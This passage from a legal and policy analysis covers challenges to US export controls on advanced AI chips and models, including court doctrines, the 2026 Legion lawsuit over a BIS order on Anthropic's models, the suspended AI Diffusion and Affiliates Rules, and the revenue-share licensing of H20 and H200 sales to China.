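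Most constitutional claims are weak, however. FedEx argued that punishing it without proof of knowledge violated due process. The district judge asked only whether the policy had a rational basis and decided that it did. FedEx did not appeal that ruling. A Chinese buyer with no presence in the United States may have no constitutional rights to assert, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have none.

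A challenger could also argue that Congress gave away too much of its lawmaking power by passing such a broad statute. Teter expects this argument to fail too. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected it in *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a criminal case under the 1979 Act, even though that Act contained the same exemption from judicial review.

A free speech challenge has come closest to defeating an export control. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. The government told him he needed an export license, and he sued in 1995. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him 2–1. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so requiring a license before publication was a prior restraint on speech. It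 also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license, that the process had no firm deadline, and that applicants could not get a refusal reviewed in court, although the lack of judicial review protects BIS against most challengers.

Bernstein's victory stopped counting as precedent later that year, when the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the larger panel ruled. But another appeals court agreed in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

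This argument would be hard to extend to an H100. A chip doesn't convey its designer's ideas to the people who use it, and a ban on exporting one restricts the sale of a machine. People can use chips to produce speech, as they can a printing press or a laptop, but a rule aimed at a machine's military uses only indirectly affects what they can say with it. The argument better fits chip designs and software source code, which the EAR also control. But the EAR exempt information that is already published, so the most obvious free speech cases fall outside the rules.

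### Challenging a rule as a defendant

A person whom the government fines or prosecutes for breaking a rule can argue that the rule is invalid because it goes beyond what ECRA authorizes. The advantage over a lawsuit is that a criminal court, which has to decide whether the defendant committed a crime, might interpret ECRA for itself without requiring a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. It is uncertain how far a court would go. Teter lists challenges to enforcement actions among the possible routes but does not expect them to succeed.

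The defense also requires someone to break the rule first and risk a large fine or prison. A company with a lawful business to protect will usually ask for a license or give up the sale. If BIS accuses it of a violation, it will usually settle, and the settlement can prevent it from making the argument in court. FedEx waived judicial review in both its 2011 settlement with BIS and its settlement of the 2017 charges. That leaves the argument mostly to accused smugglers, who are less sympathetic defendants.

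### *Loper Bright* and deference to agencies

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The decision might seem to make BIS's rules much more vulnerable, since BIS relies on broad readings of ECRA.

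*Loper Bright* probably doesn't make these challenges easier, for two reasons. First, the Supreme Court based the decision on section 706 of the APA, which is among the sections that Congress made inapplicable to ECRA. Second, Changji and FedEx lost under *ultra vires* review, not *Chevron*. The D.C. Circuit described *ultra vires* review as even more favorable to the agency than *Chevron* was, so the end of *Chevron* leaves that higher barrier in place. In June 2025, a year after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court endorsed a similarly strict test for *ultra vires* claims in a case about nuclear waste storage.

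*Loper Bright* could still help a defendant in an enforcement case, where the *ultra vires* test may not apply. It might also weaken the extra deference that the D.C. Circuit gave the executive on national security. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar possibility about the deference courts have given presidents under tariff statutes. But the Supreme Court recognized in *Loper Bright* that Congress can give an agency discretion, and a power to take "any other action as is necessary" appears to do that.

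### The tariff ruling and major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect clear authorization from Congress before they accept that an agency has a power of great economic and political significance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2023 to block the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. Controls on the world's most valuable chips are also significant, and Congress never mentioned AI chips in ECRA.

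The Supreme Court considered the major questions doctrine in a trade case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law that kept the EAR in force from 2001 to 2018. The government had collected more than $200 billion from the tariffs, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The Court ruled six to three that IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to tax it.

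The ruling supports export controls more than it threatens them. IEEPA does not mention tariffs, but it does list the power to "prevent or prohibit" exports. ECRA is more explicit still, because its whole purpose is to control exports. Chief Justice Roberts also found it significant that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century; the United States, by contrast, has had comprehensive peacetime export controls since 1949. He stressed that taxation belongs to Congress alone, but left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that involve foreign affairs.

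A challenger would also struggle to find enough votes for an argument based on the major questions doctrine. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on it. Three justices reached the same result by ordinary interpretation and thought the doctrine unnecessary. The principal dissent, which three justices supported, favored an exception for foreign affairs. The Regulatory Review concluded that the doctrine looks "more tenuous" after the case.

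A challenge to an export control also faces a difficulty that the tariff case did not, because IEEPA has no exemption like ECRA's. The major questions doctrine requires the government to show that Congress clearly granted a power, whereas in an *ultra vires* case the challenger must show that Congress clearly withheld it. No court seems to have decided which requirement prevails when a company challenges an export control. If the major questions doctrine does apply, it would be most useful against new uses of ECRA that are far from the ordinary meaning of an export, such as BIS's disputed claim to authority over cloud access.

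### The Legion lawsuit of 2026

The closest thing to a test of these questions is a lawsuit over an order about AI models. On June 12, 2026, BIS sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In response, Anthropic cut off all users. Eleven days later Legion LegalTech, a California software company whose developers in Canada had lost access, sued in federal court in Washington, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued, among other claims, that the order went beyond what ECRA allows.

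According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS had claimed authority under section 1758 of ECRA, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and under a provision of the EAR about military intelligence. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the EAR provision concerns users from only certain countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. That mismatch could have decided an ordinary APA case. After *Changji Esquel*, a court may not hear a claim that BIS has ignored the limits of its own regulation.

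The government rescinded the order before a judge could decide the case, and Legion dropped its suit by July 7, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Bernstein's case had also ended after the government changed its rules. BIS's ability to withdraw controls quickly therefore helps it in court too, because it can give up one order to avoid a precedent that would limit the next.

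Anthropic, which received the letter, did not join the lawsuit and publicly thanked the administration for working with it. Chip companies have similar reasons to stay out of court. They need BIS licenses for future sales, and a company that wins a case over one condition may have its next application refused. Other businesses may not know there is anything to challenge, because BIS regularly uses these unpublished letters to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

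## Two rules issued and then set aside: AI Diffusion and Affiliates

BIS can stop applying a control without repealing it, as it did with two rules from 2025. It announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip sales to most of the world. As part of a trade truce with China, it also suspended the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to companies owned by listed companies. Nobody could realistically have challenged either decision in court, because ECRA exempts BIS from APA lawsuits over dropping controls as well as imposing them.

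### What the AI Diffusion Rule required

BIS issued the AI Diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. Unlike earlier rules, which aimed to keep even small numbers of chips out of China, it concerned large numbers of chips going anywhere else. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reasoned that developers need large clusters of chips to train the most advanced models, so the agency could influence where those models were built by controlling where the clusters went. BIS was also still concerned about Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

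The AI Diffusion rule required a license to send chips covered by 3A090.a to any country. It sorted countries into three tiers, which determined how easily buyers there could get the chips.

| Destination | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan | No license for companies based there, if they certified that they would not pass on the chips |
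| Country Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |
| All other countries, including India, Poland and Saudi Arabia | Presumption of approval up to a national cap, then denial |

The cap was 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100s, for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. A government could double its country's cap by giving the United States security assurances.

Under an exception for low processing performance, a buyer outside D:5 and Macau could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to send the certificate to BIS. The exception did not cover sales through distributors, which would have made a buyer's total harder to track.

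Large data center companies could apply for "validated" status, which came with security requirements and a much higher limit. A validated company from a capped country could have about 40,000 H100s' worth of computing power in any one country in early 2025, with the limit rising to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep each company's clusters about a year behind the size needed to train the best models. Validated companies from the favored countries could build almost anywhere outside D:5 and Macau, but could put no more than 7% of their computing power in any single country outside the favored group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

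The rule also contained the first export control on AI model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. BIS required a license to export the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with a presumption of denial outside the favored countries. It also claimed jurisdiction over models trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR. Published weights were exempt, as were the weights of unpublished models no more capable than the best published one. People abroad could still use a controlled model over the internet.

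### Eighteen months without enforcement

Nvidia and AMD argued that the AI Diffusion rule's limits would push other countries toward Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on American AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Some AI companies supported the rule.

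On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion rule, the Trump administration issued a BIS press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Despite its title, the release did not itself rescind the rule. BIS said that it planned to publish a formal rescission and would issue a replacement rule "in the future", and that it had told enforcement staff not to enforce the existing rule until then.

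The replacement took much longer than the wording suggested. The Commerce Department sent a draft to other agencies for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The draft would have sped up approval of orders for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and required talks between governments for clusters of 200,000 or more. Meanwhile, the Diffusion Rule's text stayed in the EAR. In August 2026, the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations, still included one of the rule's license exceptions, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*. The formal rescission took effect on November 19, 2026, as part of the rule on remote access, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

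During those eighteen months, exporters faced regulations that contradicted BIS's public promise. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) advised that the rules from before January 2025 still applied. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* reached the same view more cautiously, saying that the announcement "appears to restore" the earlier rules and that this was "likely the case".

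A company selling 5,000 H100s to a Polish buyer, for example, needed no license under the older rules but did need one under the published text. If it shipped without one, it was relying entirely on the promise not to enforce that text. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, which is longer than a presidential term, so a later administration could in theory have pursued the sale. Even formally rescinding a rule does not automatically excuse violations committed while it was in force. The Justice Department, which prosecutes criminal cases, had made no such promise.

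The danger was small in practice because prosecutors would have had to prove a willful violation, and the company could have answered that it had followed BIS's public statement. The November 2026 rule says that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA reported.

BIS's promise to ignore the Diffusion Rule was less useful to a company that wanted to rely on the rule's exceptions. A sale of 1,000 H100s to a Saudi company needed a license under the older rules, but the new exception for small orders would have allowed it without one. BIS had not yet removed that exception from the EAR. But Baker McKenzie thought the new exceptions no longer applied, along with the new requirements, and BIS had not promised to honor the exceptions. The safest course was therefore to follow the older rules wherever they were stricter.

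### The Affiliates Rule and its ownership test

The Entity List restricts exports to the parties it names. DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) explains that until September 2025, BIS applied a listing to a company's branch offices but not to subsidiaries that were "legally distinct" from it. A listed company could therefore set up a shell company and order through it. BIS could list the shell too, but officials first had to discover it and vote, and by then the owner could have set up another. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that some companies have used affiliates in this way.

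The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on September 30, 2025, automatically applied the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties owned a combined 50% or more, directly or through other companies. The rule covered owners on the Entity List, BIS's list of military end users, and some sanctions lists.

Suppose A and B are both on the Entity List. The first case below uses the figures in National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*.

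| Unlisted foreign company | Owners | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|
| X | A 30%, B 20%, others 50% | Yes, because 30% + 20% = 50% |
| Y | X 60%, others 40% | Yes, because X is restricted and owns more than half |
| Z | A 49%, others 51%, but A appoints the board | No, because only ownership counts |

A and B together own half of X, which owns 60% of Y, so their combined economic interest in Y is only 30%. But the rule treats X as a restricted owner of its whole stake, so adding another layer of companies does not help A and B avoid it. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) explains that X is subject to the stricter of its two owners' restrictions, even if those come from B, the smaller owner.

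Z shows how a listed company might get around the test by selling just enough shares to fall below 50%. It could also hide its stake behind someone else's name. BIS left sellers to find the true owners. A seller that knew of a listed owner but not the size of its stake had to find out or apply for a license. Under the rule, a seller could be liable even if it did not know who owned its customer, according to Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026).

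The Affiliates Rule had a limited effect on advanced AI chips, because BIS already required a license for sales to any company whose ultimate parent is in China. It could have added companies like X, which is half owned by two listed Chinese companies, neither of which is its parent. The rule would have made more difference for less advanced goods, which unlisted companies can often buy without a license.

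### Trading the rule for rare earths

The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks. During that time, a temporary general license allowed some of the sales it would have restricted, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). On October 30, 2025, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a trade truce in Busan, South Korea. The United States would suspend the rule, and China would suspend its export restrictions on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China also agreed to issue general licenses for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users. This agreement effectively removed some controls China had maintained since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

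BIS suspended the rule on November 10, eleven days after the meeting. Under its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the rule returns automatically on November 10, 2026, "absent a future extension". BIS estimated that the suspension would save exporters 245 license applications over the year. That number is small, but it excludes sales that companies would have abandoned rather than apply for a license.

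A formal suspension, or stay, protects exporters better than a promise not to enforce, because it changes the rules. A company that sold to an unlisted subsidiary during the stay did not violate the Affiliates Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) said, however, that sellers still had a duty to investigate unknown ownership stakes. That is hard to reconcile with BIS's notice, which suspended every change the rule had made, including those to the part of the EAR that contains the red flags.

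In late September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries had extended the truce to January 10, 2027. BIS did not immediately extend the stay to match, and weeks later companies could only assume that it would, according to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). BIS published the extension on November 9, the day before the rule was due to return, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). BIS did not revise the rule or consider the public comments on it, and Crowell & Moring found no substantive reason for the extension in BIS's public statements. The stay now runs through January 10, 2027, the same date as the truce, which suggests that the truce was the reason.

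### What the flexibility gained and what it cost

The AI Diffusion Rule illustrates why the executive might need to drop a control quickly. The rule's favored group of countries included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members, so Poland, a NATO ally, faced a cap on American chips. BIS had also set limits through 2027 for an industry whose needs were hard to predict. If Congress had written those limits into law, removing them would have required another act of Congress.

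But BIS could have corrected the mistake without eighteen months of non-enforcement. It can rescind a rule without taking comments, and it suspended the Affiliates Rule within days of the Busan agreement. The delay seems to have come from disagreement within the government about what should replace the Diffusion Rule. The non-enforcement also covered the entire rule, including the worldwide license requirement that was meant to reveal Chinese purchases through third countries. In November 2026 BIS restored a license requirement for five countries, citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

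The president could use the Affiliates Rule as a bargaining chip because he could suspend it within days. He could not have offered to suspend a statute unless Congress had given him the power to waive it. The United States got access to important minerals in return, but its overall gain is less clear. China had announced its broadest rare earth restrictions on October 9, 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, so part of what the United States won may have been relief from retaliation against the rule. China's concessions on its 2023 controls are better evidence of a real gain because those controls predated the rule.

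The drawback is that a security measure became negotiable. BIS had justified the Affiliates Rule as a way to stop diversion, and the truce did nothing to keep listed companies from ordering through subsidiaries. Accepting that risk for a year could still be reasonable if American factories would otherwise run short of rare earths. But the trade also gives China a reason to threaten those supplies again when it wants another control lifted. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* suggested that the rule might remain a "negotiating instrument". The automatic return date gives the United States some leverage, but letting the rule return could end the truce and bring back China's restrictions too. BIS can legally reinstate the rule at any time, but doing so may be hard in practice.

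Companies also have a reason to wait. Checking who owns every customer takes time and often paid software, and a company that spent the money in September 2025 was preparing for a rule that then applied for six weeks. In October 2026, Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* urged exporters to prepare but warned that "another postponement could be on the horizon". It is unclear how many companies have put off the work, and most law firms advised against doing so. When BIS issued the Diffusion Rule, it gave four months' notice, partly because ECRA calls for rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely". Companies that used those months prepared for a rule that BIS abandoned two days before the deadline.

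## Selling the H20 and H200 to China in return for payment

The Trump administration gave up the Affiliates Rule for access to Chinese minerals, but it asked Nvidia and AMD for a share of their revenue in return for letting them sell AI chips to China. In August 2025 it asked for 15% on Nvidia's H20 and an AMD chip, and that December it asked for 25% on the much stronger H200 and another AMD chip. Both charges are legally doubtful, because Congress has banned fees for export licenses and the Constitution bans taxes on exports.

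### From a ban to a price

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. It cited the risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). AMD's MI308 needed a license too. The government told Nvidia the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", but in July it agreed to let sales of both chips resume.

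John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, objected to resuming H20 shipments. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, he wrote that the H20 far outperformed anything Chinese companies could make, especially in memory. He also cited a report that Tencent had trained a model on H20s, probably with enough computing power to meet BIS's definition of a supercomputer. If so, Tencent was already using the chips in the way the government had warned about in April.

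In August, President Trump announced that Nvidia would get its licenses if it paid 15% of its H20 revenue from China. He wanted the company to "pay us as a country something" (quoted in Dong). AMD agreed to the same terms. The deal raised very little because Beijing, citing security concerns, told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s but stopped making them. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter ending in October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call, so the government's share of those sales would have been at most $7.5 million.

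In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%, a larger share than for the H20. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). On January 14, 2026, Trump signed Proclamation 11,002, which put a 25% import tariff on certain advanced chips. BIS published its new license rule the next day. The rule does not mention the 25%, an omission that became important to the legal argument.

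### The January 2026 rule

The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that fall below two performance limits. One limit is on *total DRAM bandwidth*, the speed at which the processor can exchange data with its memory.

| | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | under 21,000 | under 6,500 | |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,830 | 4,800 | Yes |
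| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS named the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The MI325X is so close to the TPP limit that BIS probably set the limit to fit it. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia chip generation after the H200's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also set many conditions for the applicant, including a cap on quantity. Exports of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the chip's launch. The regulation measures this amount in aggregate total processing performance, while BIS's explanation of the rule counts chips, but the two give the same result for a single model. If Nvidia had sold one million H200s to American users, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would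 have no American sales and so an allowance of zero. The cap therefore removes much of the reason to build chips just for the Chinese market.

The applicant must also certify that its exports won't delay any American order for any of its advanced chips, or take foundry capacity away from American users. This is a demanding promise if BIS applies it literally. In November 2025 Nvidia's management said foundry capacity was constraining supply. Reuters reported that a month later the company told Chinese clients it planned to add H200 production for them. Dong notes that TSMC makes the H200 with the same manufacturing processes as Nvidia's newer chips, so extra H200s for China could easily displace chips that Americans want.

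The conditions on customers cover remote users as well as the buyer. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use and that no company on the Entity List is involved or will get remote access. It must also send BIS the buyer's screening procedures, a description of its physical security, and a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other countries. A buyer that rents out computing power must agree not to give the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS authorizes it. Read literally, this condition would stop Alibaba, which sells cloud services and publishes the weights of many of its models, from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s. BIS said it would routinely check the certifications, but much of the information comes from the Chinese buyer.

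Before export, an independent laboratory must test a sample from each shipment and confirm the chips' specifications. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the sale. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason, which suspends case-by-case review for exporters using it until they find another.

Only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau qualify for case-by-case review. Direct shipments from Taiwan still face a presumption of denial, so TSMC's chips must first be shipped to the United States. The same presumption covers Chinese companies' data centers in other countries, so ByteDance can get a license for an H200 in Beijing more easily than for one in Malaysia.

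### The legal objections

ECRA bans any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. To prove that the 15% deal violated this ban, a challenger would have to show that the payment was a fee and that the government charged it in connection with the applications.

The government could deny that the payment was a fee, since 15% of revenue has nothing to do with the cost of reviewing an application. But the payment would then resemble a tax. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court distinguished fees for particular services from charges that raise general revenue, which resemble taxes. Only Congress can authorize a tax, and no statute authorized this one. Calling the payment voluntary is not convincing either, because the companies agreed to it in order to get licenses.

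The words "in connection with" leave more room for argument. The companies owed the money on completed sales, after BIS had finished considering their applications. The broader reading still seems more natural, because Trump made payment a condition of approval, and setting the conditions for approval is part of considering an application.

The constitutional objection rests on the Export Clause, which provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." A challenger has to show that the charge is a tax, that it falls on exporting, and that the goods leave from a state.

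Two Supreme Court decisions make it easier to show that a charge is a tax on exporting, because they apply the Export Clause to taxes that do not fall on the goods themselves. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), IBM objected to a federal tax on insurance premiums paid to foreign insurers, because some of its policies covered goods on their way abroad. Congress had not aimed the tax at exports, but the Court held that the government could not collect it on those policies. The Court followed a 1915 decision that treated insurance as an integral part of exporting.

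*United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998) concerned a charge of 0.125% of the value of cargo, which paid for maintaining harbors. The government defended it as a user fee, a payment for services received. The Court unanimously rejected that defense for exports, because a ship's use of a harbor depends on factors such as its size and time in port, not on the value of its cargo. A charge of 15% of revenue is even harder to defend as a user fee, since the companies received no service that varied with their sales.

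The case against the 15% charge is weakest on the requirement that the goods leave from a state, because Nvidia's chips can go straight from Taiwan to China. William Reinsch raised this difficulty in *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Dong, who works for an advocacy group and thinks both charges are illegal, accepts that some cases support this defense but notes that the Supreme Court has not squarely decided the point.

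### Recasting the payment as a tariff

For the H200, the administration collects its 25% when the chips arrive in the United States from Taiwan for testing. This route lets it treat the payment as an import tariff and avoid the ban on export taxes, as Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* explained.

This gave the charge a statutory basis. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. The Supreme Court upheld import fees under Section 232 in 1976, and in *Learning Resources* it cited the section as an example of a law that does authorize tariffs. The president can therefore impose a tariff on chips in general, but it is less clear that he can impose this one.

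The Commerce Department found that the United States makes too few chips to meet its own needs and depends on foreign suppliers. An ordinary tariff could reduce that dependence by making imports more expensive. But Proclamation 11,002 exempts the imports on which the country depends, which are chips for American data centers, research, startups, consumer products and government. It also lets the Commerce Secretary exempt further uses. The tariff falls mainly, and perhaps only, on chips that enter the country because BIS requires it and then leave again. The Congressional Research Service suggested that a court might see this as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs".

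The best defense of the tariff is that Nvidia could avoid it by having the chips made in the United States, so it encourages domestic production for export. Judges have also usually deferred to presidents on tariffs, though *Loper Bright* may have made them less likely to do so.

The tariff helps the government defend the arrangement against ECRA's fee ban. BIS charges nothing, and an American-made H200 could get a license without anyone paying the 25%. A challenger would have to argue that the ban's phrase "in connection with" covers a tariff imposed under a different statute. It supports that argument that the proclamation and the license rule came a day apart and carried out a single announced deal. Still, a judge who requires a "clear and mandatory" prohibition, as the D.C. Circuit did in *Changji Esquel*, might not find one here.

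Bringing the chips to the United States has the opposite effect under the Export Clause. The administration gave up its best defense of the 15%, because the H200s now leave for China from American soil. It would be awkward for the government to claim that the chips were imported but not then exported from a state, so it must rely on the charge being imposed at import. But under the clause, the Supreme Court looks at how a tax works in practice, and this one is a charge on a stop that the government requires before export. Because the tariff is a percentage of the chips' value, *U.S. Shoe* makes it hard to defend as payment for the testing or for anything else.

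Recasting the charge is therefore a better response to the statutory objection than to the constitutional one. The difference affects whether the arrangement can last, because Congress could amend ECRA or Section 232 to permit the charge but cannot authorize a tax that the Export Clause forbids.

### Who could sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs *standing*, meaning a concrete injury that the challenged action caused and that a ruling could remedy. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest injury because they make the payments, but they are unlikely to sue a government whose licenses they need.

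Dong lists many other possible plaintiffs. Some are harmed by the licenses, including Chinese chipmakers that now face more competition, American AI developers whose Chinese rivals get better chips, and customers whose orders arrive late. Dong argues that Trump would not have granted the licenses without the payments, so the payments caused these injuries. A judge could accept this and still find that a ruling would not help these plaintiffs, because the government might give up the money and leave the licenses in place.

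States are more promising plaintiffs because the charge itself harms them. California taxes a share of Nvidia's net income, and the charge reduces that income unless Nvidia can pass the cost on to buyers. The Supreme Court has let states sue over a direct loss of specific tax revenues. A state would have to show that it had actually lost revenue, and the loss would be small while sales to China were small.

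As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service had described one lawsuit over the payments. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware, claiming that the payments violate ECRA. They asked only to see company records, so the suit would not settle the legal questions about the payments.

### What BIS approved

The scale of the licensing became public on November 19, 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released BIS's records. Goel explains in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that ECRA lets the committee disclose such records if it decides that withholding them is contrary to the national interest. Congress can publish these licensing decisions but cannot block them without passing a law, a limit the AI OVERWATCH Act would change.

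Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved total is more than 17 times the 50,000 H100s that a country like Poland could have received over three years under the AI Diffusion Rule. Of 54 applications up to May 11, 2026, BIS approved 21, rejected one and returned nine without a decision, with 23 still under review, according to a Russian-language report, *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026). The returned applications included all five for ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba data centers in Southeast Asia, and those five covered more than 1.1 million chips.

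The table lists seven of the buyers, which account for about half of the approved chips.

| Buyer | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies? |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 150,000 | No |
| Tencent | 150,000 | Since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Since June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Since June 2026 |
| Li Auto | 8,260 | No |
| Great Wall Motor | 4,800 | No |
| BYD | 4,000 | Since June 2026 |

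According to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, only Tencent was formally on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon had added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February but withdrew that version. Being on the list does not bar a company from receiving exports. For Alibaba, BIS approved 75,000 of the approximately 950,000 chips requested.

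The smaller companies raise more doubt about the screening. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (The Business Times, 2026) describes New York Times reporters' visits to the registered addresses of New Matrix and Maginfra, two recently founded companies that BIS had cleared to assemble H200s into servers. Both offices appeared deserted. Corporate records connect New Matrix's owners to a private equity fund on the Entity List, and Maginfra shares staff and patents with Inspur, a server maker also on the list. These ties don't prove that either company would misuse the chips, but an applicant can truthfully certify that no listed company is involved even if a listed company is working through a new one. Even the suspended Affiliates Rule would have covered such companies only if listed parties owned at least half of them.

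The Commerce Department replied that the rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. Nvidia said its approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

### How many chips arrived

Reports on whether China received any H200s seem to conflict, mainly because they cover different months. In February 2026 a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). None of the approved chips had shipped by May 11. Some headlines in November still said that no chips had arrived, but they were based on records that ended in May.

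In July, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that H200 shipments had begun but were "very few" (The Standard, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent by August (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). Beijing was now admitting H200s under its own case-by-case import licenses, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

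By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting the Chinese government's permission to import them, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so an exporter could count those chips as delivered while a customer in Beijing was still waiting for them.

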